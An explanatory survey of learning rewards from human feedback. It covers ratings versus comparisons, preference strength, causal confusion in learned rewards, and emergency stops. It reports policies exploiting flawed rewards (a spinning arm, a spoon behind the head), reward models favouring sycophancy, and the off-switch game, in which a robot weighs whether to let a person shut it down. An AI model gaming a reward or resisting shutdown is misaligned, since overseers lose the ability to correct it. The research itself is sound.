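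The dog experiment doesn't fit the advantage formula exactly. An alright dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of about zero, yet it received the harshest average feedback. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant. People seem to have punished the lack of improvement, or compared the dog's route partly with the ideal one.

How a program should interpret feedback depends on which account is right. An early method called TAMER fits a model to people's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues say this treats feedback as a sample of the optimal action values, which don't change as the learner improves. But trainers tend to praise less once a behaviour is established, and MacGlashan and colleagues report a case in which TAMER unlearned a behaviour as a result. A system that treats praise as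 ordinary reward has a different problem, since it can learn to repeat a loop of actions that keeps earning praise.

MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, skips the reward model and uses feedback directly as the advantage when it updates the policy. A learned behaviour therefore doesn't change when feedback on it fades to zero. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if people's feedback is the advantage. The drawback is that a person has to keep watching, whereas a trained reward model can provide the feedback instead.

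### Comparisons, ties and answers that nobody likes

In a comparison, the rater judges each answer against the other instead of against a remembered scale, so a generous rater and a harsh one can make the same choice. But a comparison doesn't show how good either answer is, since the better of two terrible answers wins just as an excellent one does. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that a reward model trained on 0–4 ratings gave scores mostly within that range, where a 4 means "perfectly helpful". Their best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which mean little except relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard every answer below a fixed standard therefore needs ratings.

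The (0.5, 0.5) label for a tie pushes the two scores together. Bansal and colleagues instead discard ties before training. Wang and colleagues gave people no tie button so that they would have to choose, but 22% of pairs still tied, with an average of zero across three people's answers, and the team discarded them. Some evidence supports their concern about the tie button. Among the aesthetics experts, the share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7%, and those who used more ties agreed less with the group.

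"Neither" is a different answer from "equal". Wang and colleagues offered the option "neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless, and excluded those pairs from the data. Excluding them is sensible for a loss that uses only differences between scores, but it discards the information that both responses were bad, which two thumbs-down clicks would have recorded.

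### How much better?

Developers can also ask how strong a preference is. Wang and colleagues used three levels, m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and tried two ways of using them. If d is the winner's score minus the loser's, the losses are

- plain Bradley–Terry: −log σ(d)
- margin, which Meta used for Llama 2: −log σ(d − m)
- scaled: −m log σ(d)

With d = 1 and a "much better" label, the standard loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss pushes the gap between the scores to at least about m, while the scaled loss counts a strong preference as if three people had given it. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the right answer higher, the scaled version reached 92.7% and the other two 91.5%.

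Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons can't identify the best chatbot if they don't record how strong each preference is. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly nicer wording on two others. B wins two comparisons out of three. A developer who cares most about the medical error prefers A, and one who cares most about wording prefers B, but both would give the same answers on every prompt. No algorithm given only those answers can satisfy both. The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it concerns trade-offs between prompts. On any single prompt, the order of preference is still enough to identify the better response.

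Their remedy is to ask labellers how much money an improvement would be worth. Five labellers gave over 25,000 of these judgments and said that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In a small test, labellers said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of cases, against 83% for training on the order alone. The gains were smaller in full chatbot training. The new model produced the preferred answer about as often as the old one (51.6% against 51.1%), did better when valuable improvements counted for more (56.7% against 52.8%), and did worse on matters of style. The labellers paid no real money, so the amounts are only what they said they would pay.

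Weak preferences may be too unreliable to be of much use. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They picked the same answer 68% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Chance alone would give 50%. These figures are rough because only 75 comparisons were repeated, but the researchers considered the weak preferences unreliable enough to exclude them from later tests.

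### Rankings and the information in an answer

Ranking k answers produces k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. The ranking A, B, C, D gives six: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. These comparisons are not independent, because once A beats B and B beats C, the ranking forces A to beat C. A single mistake can also affect several comparisons. If a person puts D first by mistake, three of the six are reversed. A learner that multiplies the probabilities of all six as if they were independent will be too confident.

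The noisy-choice model can avoid this by treating the ranking as three successive choices:

P(A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D) = P(A from A, B, C, D) × P(B from B, C, D) × P(C from C, D)

Information theory puts a limit on what any answer can convey. If the learner thinks the person will choose the first option with probability p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and less for every other value. If the learner is already 98% sure of the answer, asking yields 0.14 bits. Mistakes reduce the information further. If a person gives the wrong answer at random a quarter of the time, a question yields at most 0.19 bits about which option is really better.

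| Answer | Possible answers | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 |
| Best of five | 5 | 2.3 |
| Ranking of three | 6 | 2.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Ranking of five | 120 | 6.9 |

The limits for "best of five" and "ranking of three" are close, which is consistent with an experiment in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). In a driving task and a lunar-lander task, a learner that received rankings of three options did as well as one that was told which of five was best. People ranking three also have fewer behaviours to look at. Longer rankings are tiring, so some projects ask only for the best few answers, or for quality tiers with no order inside each tier.

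Ratings rarely carry as much information as their scale allows. If 85% of ratings on a five-point scale are 1s or 5s, each carries at most 1.7 bits instead of 2.3, and errors reduce that further. The extra bits are also useful only if they concern something the developer wants to know. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* includes an analysis of a dataset with comparisons, scores and written critiques of the same answers. Individual comparisons already held most of the information needed to recover the group's overall preference, and the scores and critiques added little. As the survey acknowledges, measuring feedback by how well it recovers an overall preference favours comparisons. Locating an error in a chain of reasoning, for example, would need more than a choice between two answers.

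### Ratings against comparisons with real people

Several studies have collected both ratings and comparisons from people, with mixed results on which is more consistent. Among the aesthetics experts, the correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's was higher with comparisons (0.78 to 0.92) than with ratings (0.71 to 0.87). Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, also found higher agreement with comparisons when eight people judged how well captions matched images.

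Translation gave the opposite result. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes five-point ratings and comparisons as similarly reliable, but found ratings easier to learn from and better for training the translation system. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Those figures come after filtering, which removed inconsistent raters from the ratings but disputed translations from the comparisons.

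Bansal and colleagues separately collected ratings and comparisons of the same 500 pairs of chatbot answers, and found that the two methods disagreed on about 60% of them. Most of these disagreements were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The methods produced opposite winners in 14% of pairs and the same winner in 27%, so when both produced a winner, they contradicted each other about a third of the time. The researchers' interviews suggest that people attend to different qualities in the two tasks. In one example, those comparing the answers preferred a dense one to a dull one, while those rating them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

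Disagreement between raters isn't always error. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) presents 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Each answer was rated 25 times, and raters disagreed much more about some answers than others, as one would expect if some answers are matters of taste.

How long a judgement takes depends on the material. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people judged clips of simulated robots and gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison covers two clips, so people judged more clips a minute when comparing (about 17). Minni and colleagues also found comparisons faster on average. Comparing long texts takes far longer. For *EstLLM* (2026), 74 students each compared 24 pairs of two-turn conversations in Estonian on several criteria, and the median time was 2 hours 24 minutes, or six minutes a pair.

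Rating several answers side by side may combine the advantages of both methods. When Zouhar and colleagues showed translators three translations at once and asked for a separate score for each, the time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. The translators also marked fewer errors per passage (1.5 instead of 1.9), so they may have saved some of that time by checking less thoroughly. A strong translation on the screen slightly lowered the scores of the others.

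The best evidence on how ratings and comparisons affect performance comes from Wang and colleagues, who had people rate and compare the same chatbot answers and trained large reward models on each kind of data. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench. Models trained on comparisons scored 92.7% when the data included how strongly people preferred one answer and 91.5% when it didn't. Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave 93.7%. However, people saw both answers when they rated them, which gave them a reference point that ordinary ratings lack.

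Bansal and colleagues found that which type of reward model does better can depend on how people judge the results. They used a reward model trained on comparisons and another trained on ratings to pick the best of 64 chatbot answers, then asked people to judge the picks against another language model's answers. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points. The training labels came from GPT-3.5, not from people, and included almost twice as many comparisons as ratings. Even so, the result suggests that a test can favour a reward model trained on the same type of feedback that the test uses.

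### Comparisons in 2026

Chatbot developers still favour comparisons because they are easy to collect and fit the standard training methods. Developers can also skip the reward model with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot itself to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. KTO also skips the reward model, but it uses critiques, training the chatbot on single answers that people have marked desirable or undesirable.

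Some comparisons come from users instead of paid annotators. A chatbot shows two answers, and the user picks one. Users know their own subject better than a hired annotator does, but many click carelessly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) therefore proposes estimating each user's attentiveness from their past choices.

Other AI models supply many more comparisons. *TaP* (2025) used language models to compare answers in pairs, because a model scoring answers one at a time often gave similar answers the same score. At least five models judged each pair, and they saw it in both orders, since language models tend to favour a particular position. People have this bias too, but apparently less of it. In Wang and colleagues' data, people preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%, and part of that gap may reflect better answers in second place. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025)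 cautions that AI judges are more likely to show biases towards position and length when they compare answers than when they score them. In robotics, comparing still worked better in *TrustRoboReward* (2026), where a reward model's judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with people's when it compared two behaviours and 0.42 when it scored one.

Developers don't need a judge's opinion when a program can check the result. Software tests can show whether code works, a proof checker can confirm a proof, and a program can compare an agent's tool calls with what changed. These rewards contain little noise, but they cover only what the check measures. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, and no program can verify that a condolence letter is tactful. Comparisons remain useful for those qualities, whether the judge is a person or another model.

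## How rewards learned from comparisons mistake correlation for cause

A comparison shows which of two behaviours a person preferred, but not why. If the preferred behaviours also share an irrelevant feature, the reward model can learn to reward that feature instead of the one the person cared about. Researchers call this mistake *causal confusion*. It is hard to notice because the model may predict people's answers almost perfectly until someone uses it to train a policy.

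### Two features that always go together

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every comparison, the person prefers a clip of the arm picking up a large red box to a clip of it picking up a small blue one.

Let x₁ be 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, and let x₂ be 1 for red and 0 for blue. If the reward model is R̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the Bradley–Terry probability that the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one is σ(w₁ + w₂). Only the sum of the weights affects the fit, so a model with all its weight on colour fits as well as one with the same weight on size. The two models differ on a pair the person never saw, a large blue box against a small red one, where the probability of choosing the large box is σ(w₁ − w₂).

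| Weight on size, weight on colour | Large red preferred to small blue | Large blue preferred to small red |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0, 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The data can't show which weights are right, so the weights the model learns depend on the training procedure. Gradient descent starting from zero raises each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two clips. If colour differs three times as much as size in the camera's numbers, it gets three times the weight and accounts for nine times as much of the gap between the scores. The model will then score a small red box above a large blue one.

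Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation, with cubes instead of boxes and labels that always favoured the larger cube. For a picking task, the reward model ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly when the colours matched the training data, and 54.0% when the colours were swapped. The accuracy of a model that used camera images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, much worse than guessing, so that model must have been relying on colour. But data that allow this mistake don't always cause it. A model for pushing cubes, which didn't use images, still ranked 98.7% of pairs correctly after the swap.

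Optimization makes the problem worse, because a policy can learn to reach situations where the two features no longer occur together. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a grid world where an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success. But if the reward model rewards calm water, the agent can earn the reward by standing still anywhere.

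### Accurate reward models and useless robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this failure in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They use the term *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but produces bad behaviour when a policy trains on it.

They simulated three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then varied how often it acted at random, from never to always. This gave 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in every possible pair, which gave 52,326 preferences. They trained a small neural network to learn a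 reward from these preferences, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

More data helped a lot in only one task, feeding, where the success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 preferences to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set. Over the same range, Reacher rose from 4.0% to 10.0%, and itch scratching never exceeded 1.3%.

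Reinforcement learning found behaviour that the learned rewards scored above successful behaviour, so the fault lay in the rewards and not in a failure to optimise them. Tien and colleagues showed this by using the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 and the one trained on the true reward scored 3.4. The learned reward also gave its own policy the higher score in feeding (277 against 124) and itch scratching (16.6 against 10.3).

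The same check can also show that the reward model is not at fault. In a simulated running task, the reward learned from the largest dataset scored the good policy at 816 and the policy trained on that reward at 191. This ranking was correct, so the poor running in that case was mainly a failure of reinforcement learning. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

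### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin very fast, ignoring the target, even though the reward model had correctly ranked trajectories with a folded arm below trajectories that reached the target. To find out what had changed, Tien and colleagues made *saliency maps*, which show how much the predicted reward would change if any one input rose slightly. Each map gives the gradient of the reward with respect to each state and action feature at each moment of a trajectory. They also recorded how widely each feature varied.

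The model gave a small positive weight to the speed of the joints, because fast movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the training data. This hardly mattered at ordinary speeds. But a spinning arm reaches speeds far above those in the data, and at those speeds even a small weight added more reward than the arm lost by missing the target.

In the feeding task, the mistake involved a feature that did matter. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, which can't be negative. The reward model instead used the signed difference between their positions, which is positive in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative behind it. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so a smaller value almost always meant a better position. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

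The reward learned for the scratching robot had a similar error involving signed distance. It also rewarded the movement of two arm joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while keeping the tip near the itch.

Saliency maps work well here because the inputs are a few dozen named numbers. A chatbot's reward model takes words as input, so researchers often look for meaningful features inside the network instead, for example with sparse autoencoders.

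### Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

A saliency map shows what the model responds to, but not how wrong its rewards are overall. For that, Tien and colleagues used EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure developed by Gleave and others. EPIC first removes differences between two reward functions that can't affect which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of states and actions, and converts it to a distance:

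D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. It depends heavily on the states chosen to measure it. On the data used to train the reward model, a larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233). On the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, the larger network was further away (0.707 against 0.598), and its reward was essentially uncorrelated with the true reward.

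They also estimated how much the states and actions of the policy trained on the learned reward differed from those in the reward model's training data. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and used it to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If the classifier can separate them easily, the policy is producing states and actions unlike those in the training data, and the reward model's predictions for them are less reliable.

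This suggests penalizing the policy for reaching unfamiliar states, and chatbot training commonly includes a similar penalty. Tien and colleagues reduced the reward by a multiple of the estimated divergence, trying multipliers from 0.01 to 10, but performance got worse. The estimate came from a fixed classifier, so the policy apparently learned to exploit errors in both the classifier and the reward model.

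### What makes misidentification more likely

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving. The reward model also received distractor features, which were joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed these features. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, where the main error came from a relevant feature.

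Larger networks didn't reliably help. Results improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the full dataset, and larger networks tended to do worse with small datasets.

**Noise in the preferences.** The team simulated four imperfect users. The first chose noisily, following the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The second gave less weight to what happened early in a clip, the third declined to compare two clips when both were bad, and the fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. All four made the resulting policies worse. Test accuracy was a poor guide to this, since models trained on data from the first and third users matched or beat the model trained on error-free answers but led to far worse policies. The first user mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, yet collecting more of its answers seemed to make matters worse.

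**Hidden causes.** In another set of feeding runs, a policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model's input included everything the true reward depended on. When the input left out what happened to the food, success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited input succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the task didn't require the missing information. The estimated KL divergence was 45.7 with the food hidden and 4.7 with it visible. In this case, the EPIC distance was already 0.684 on the training data, so the problem would have been detectable before any policy was trained.

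**Complex causes.** A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the information it needed to learn this, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and no distractors. Performance improved sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory, and so never learns a rule that combines several conditions.

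These experiments are well controlled, but they differ greatly from ordinary RLHF. A formula supplied the preferences, so they include none of the misunderstandings or habits of real people. The main reward network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and the main results are averages over only three training runs. The exact success rates may not carry over to other systems, but high accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee good behaviour, whatever the size of the network.

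### Length, formatting and agreement in chatbots

Thorough chatbot answers are usually longer than careless ones, and clear answers often have paragraphs, so a reward model can learn to reward length or layout for its own sake. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists exclamation marks and bold text among the cues that can raise a score.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured several of these biases in five reward models. To test for length bias, they paired wrong answers to school maths questions with correct answers that were either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477). A model unaffected by length would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five picked it more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove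 a preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded. These models had learned the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

The models also penalised doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. To test for sycophancy, the researchers selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models preferred that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

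The preference for long answers was easier to correct than the preference for agreement. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the older model's internal activity that separated padded answers from concise ones. When they removed it, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. The same method couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right. That makes sense, because agreeing is the correct response when the user is right.

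Some of these biases aren't strictly causal confusion. If annotators choose longer answers because length impresses them, length did cause their choices, and the reward model has learned their behaviour correctly. The error is treating those choices as evidence of quality. If annotators cared only about thoroughness and longer answers happened to be more thorough, a model that rewards length has learned a correlate instead of the cause. The two cases can produce identical data, but they need different remedies. Showing annotators more varied answers can fix the second but not the first, because length would still impress them.

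The evidence on sycophancy suggests that the judgments themselves are partly at fault. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to the preferences of an AI model guided by written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, and the fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper also tries forbidding positive weights on behaviours that developers have listed as undesirable, but this only works for behaviours they thought to list. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, for a significant share of prompts containing a misconception, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the mistake.

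### Fixing one bias can create another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted points for length while training a small chatbot, to stop it from writing too much. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments). But the chatbot also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The same training without a penalty caused neither problem.

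A likely reason is that caveats add length, so a length penalty discourages them. Reward models also already give higher scores to confident answers, so when the policy had less to gain from length, it relied more on confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward model and test data but different starting chatbots. The correction succeeds without side effects in one case, succeeds with side effects in another, and fails in the other two. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to examine a chatbot's answers after training it on the corrected reward, and check other features as well as the corrected one. None of the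 30 published works they surveyed reported all the necessary evidence.

### Three ways to build a causal reward model

Recent methods try to teach the reward model which features matter instead of correcting its biases one at a time.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds counterfactual examples to the training data. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Rewriting can change other things too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer helps with the new question, so their differences in length and style shouldn't affect the score.

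On RewardBench, Crome raised the accuracy of one 9-billion-parameter reward model from 81.2% to 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for an earlier data-augmentation method. Crome also beat that method on 21 of 23 tests that altered the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing. With a Bradley–Terry model, however, it did worse than the earlier method on the hardest chat questions. Crome doesn't need a list of irrelevant cues, but it assumes that a language model can identify the relevant qualities and change one without changing the others much. It also relies on the reward model applying what it learns from irrelevant answers to relevant ones.

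*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the data. Its reward model, CausalRM, splits the network's internal description of an answer into two parts, and only the "causal" part can affect the reward. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the network to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original description.

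To test CausalRM, researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, this lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points. Policies trained with CausalRM also solved 74.0% of problems on the main maths benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for policies trained with the ordinary reward model.

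However, this method doesn't guarantee that the "causal" part contains causes. Training pushes everything that predicts preferences into that part, which would include colour in the box example because it predicts them perfectly. The added phrase was easier to rule out because it wasn't a perfect predictor. If the researchers added it to each answer independently, it appeared only on the rejected answer in about 4% of training pairs, and on both answers or neither in another 32%.

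In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) examine when the wanted features can be recovered. They assume that hidden variables generate the text, and that some of them depend on an irrelevant attribute S, such as length. They prove that the variables independent of S can be recovered as a group if changes in S affect the others strongly enough. Their method, CARD, trains a network to compress text into two groups of variables, penalises any dependence between S and one of the groups, and fits the reward using only that group.

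One experiment paired the phrase "Yes, you are right." with correct answers during training, then varied how often the two appeared together in testing. CARD's worst accuracy was 63%, against 47% for an ordinary reward model and about 50% for guessing. Another experiment paired a product's colour or size with positive or negative reviews, and CARD's worst accuracy was 60%, against 31% for the ordinary model. These are large improvements, but even 63% is poor. The experiments used small, old language models and didn't train a chatbot on the resulting rewards.

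The guarantee also has a drawback. If longer answers really do tend to be more thorough, a reward that excludes everything related to length must exclude thoroughness too.

Ng and colleagues have a second theorem for cases where nobody knows which attribute is irrelevant. It uses feedback from several people to find the features that influence all of them. It requires, among other things, that everyone cares about all the wanted features and that no irrelevant feature influences everyone. The second condition means the theorem doesn't cover the most worrying biases, which are the ones all annotators share. If every annotator is a little too impressed by confident answers, the method can't distinguish confidence from a quality that everyone wants.

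### Are comparisons to blame?

Other types of feedback can have the same problem. Suppose the person in the box example rated each clip instead, giving every large red box a 9 and every small blue box a 3. The ratings would give more information about how much better the large box was, but they would still fit a reward for either colour or size. Demonstrations would be just as ambiguous if the person only picked up large red boxes. Tien and colleagues cite earlier work that found causal confusion in systems that copy experts directly.

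An agent can mistake correlation for cause even when it is trained on a perfect reward. Chen and colleagues give the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent trained on the true reward for collecting the coin can learn to run right and ignore the coin when it appears elsewhere.

The error in the box example therefore comes mostly from the choice of clips. Suppose a learner starts with a 50% probability that the person wants large boxes and a 50% probability that they want red ones, with a weight of 2 on the wanted feature. A thousand comparisons of large red boxes with small blue ones would leave both probabilities at 50%. If the person instead chose a large blue box over a small red one, that single comparison would raise the probability of "large" to 88%, and a second such choice would raise it to 98%.

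Hwang and colleagues provide some evidence that varied training data helps. They trained a single model on camera images from four tasks, with the larger cube red in two tasks and blue in the other two. After the colours were swapped, the model's accuracy was 53.3% on the picking task and 58.7% on a pulling task, compared with 16.7% and 5.3% for models trained on each task alone. But accuracy on picking stayed at 16.7% when they combined only two tasks. In a separate experiment without images, increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 made little difference to models that learned from preferences alone.

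Choosing comparisons more carefully can also help. Chen and colleagues select the recording whose place in a ranking would be most informative about the reward, then collect comparisons until they have found that place. In a grid world with lava, policies trained on the resulting reward had an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning with the same number of comparisons. The researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, with only five runs per method. Two simpler ways of selecting comparisons often did no better than the standard method. All of these methods choose from existing recordings, so they can't separate two features that occur together in every recording.

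RLHF usually runs in a loop, partly because collecting new behaviour from the current policy should fill such gaps. But when Tien and colleagues did this for 50 rounds, adding comparisons with ten new trajectories each time, the policy still performed badly, even though the reward model remained accurate on test pairs. The experiment was preliminary, with only brief retraining in each round. Wider coverage also can't help when the model has no access to the relevant feature, as with the hidden food.

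A person who knows that size mattered cannot say so by choosing a clip, but could say so directly with an importance label. Comparisons do, however, make it easy to show two behaviours that differ in only one respect. Comparing a large red box with a small red one would have taught the robot about size without teaching it anything about colour.

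## Emergency stops

An emergency stop reveals even less about a person's reasons than a choice between two clips. It shows that something ahead looked worse than having the robot do nothing, but not which step was the problem or what the robot should have done instead. It also constrains the reward less than a comparison can, because a comparison can pair any two behaviours, while a stop only compares a behaviour with a shortened version of itself. Stops are still worth learning from, mainly because they take no extra work, since people who supervise robots already press the button to prevent damage.

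### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea that a stop is evidence about the reward, though the paper set out to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. In the game, the robot can take an action immediately, propose it and wait for the person's response, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the household robot could tidy its owner's desk. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10 because the owner arranged the piles of paper deliberately. Tidying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot leaves its off switch working and waits, an owner who makes no mistakes will allow the tidying only when it helps, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

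This result holds only if the robot is uncertain and the owner is fairly competent. In the example, waiting loses its advantage once the owner makes the wrong choice 40% of the time. A robot that is certain the tidying would help gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the owner might stop it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the mathematics, partly because an earlier version represented an irrational person as trying to minimise their own utility.

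An emergency stop is evidence of a person's preferences only because their decision to stop the robot depends on what its action is worth to them. If lightning cut the power, the robot would also stop, but it would learn nothing about those preferences.

### Two ways to interpret a stop

Jeon and colleagues extended the idea to a robot that is partway through a task. The person can halt the robot or let it continue, and a halted robot stays where it is for the remaining time. The probability of a stop is then

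P(stop) = σ(β (R(path so far, then standing still) − R(full planned path)))

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the person sees the whole planned trajectory and chooses when it should end. The options are all the possible stopping times, including the end of the plan:

P(stop after step t) = exp(β R(first t steps)) / Σₖ exp(β R(first k steps))

Suppose the robot plans to clean a tile (worth 1), clean another (1), drag a wet mop across the carpet (−5) and wipe a wooden table (2). The owner stops it after the second step, and β = 1.

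The full plan has a return of 1 + 1 − 5 + 2 = −1. If the reward for standing still is 0, stopping has a return of 2, and the stop-or-continue formula gives the stop a probability of σ(3) = 0.95. If the reward for standing still is −1 per step, perhaps because the robot is blocking the hallway, stopping has a return of 0, and the probability falls to σ(1) = 0.73.

The stopping-time formula spreads the probability over four options:

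| Last step the robot completes | Return so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.258 |
| Two | 2 | 0.702 |
| Three | −3 | 0.005 |
| Four (no stop) | −1 | 0.035 |

The stop is less probable here, at 0.70, mostly because stopping after one tile would have been nearly as good.

The stopping-time formula has no term for standing still, so it treats the time after a stop as worth zero. As a result, adding a constant to every step's reward can change the probability it gives. Adding 2 per step lowers the probability of the stop from 0.70 to 0.26, because finishing the plan becomes the best option. The stop-or-continue probability doesn't change if standing still also gains 2 per step, because both options last equally long.

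The two formulas also lead to different inferences from the timing of the stop. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the owner objects to wet carpets or to the robot cleaning the table, so the rewards could be 1, 1, −5, 2 or 1, 1, 2, −5. It starts by treating the two possibilities as equally likely.

| Stop | Formula | Probability if the carpet is the problem | Probability if the table is the problem | Resulting belief that it is the carpet |
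|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step two | Stop or continue | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| After step two | Stopping time | 0.70 | 0.11 | 86% |
| After step three | Stop or continue | 0.12 | 0.99 | 11% |
| After step three | Stopping time | 0.005 | 0.84 | 0.6% |

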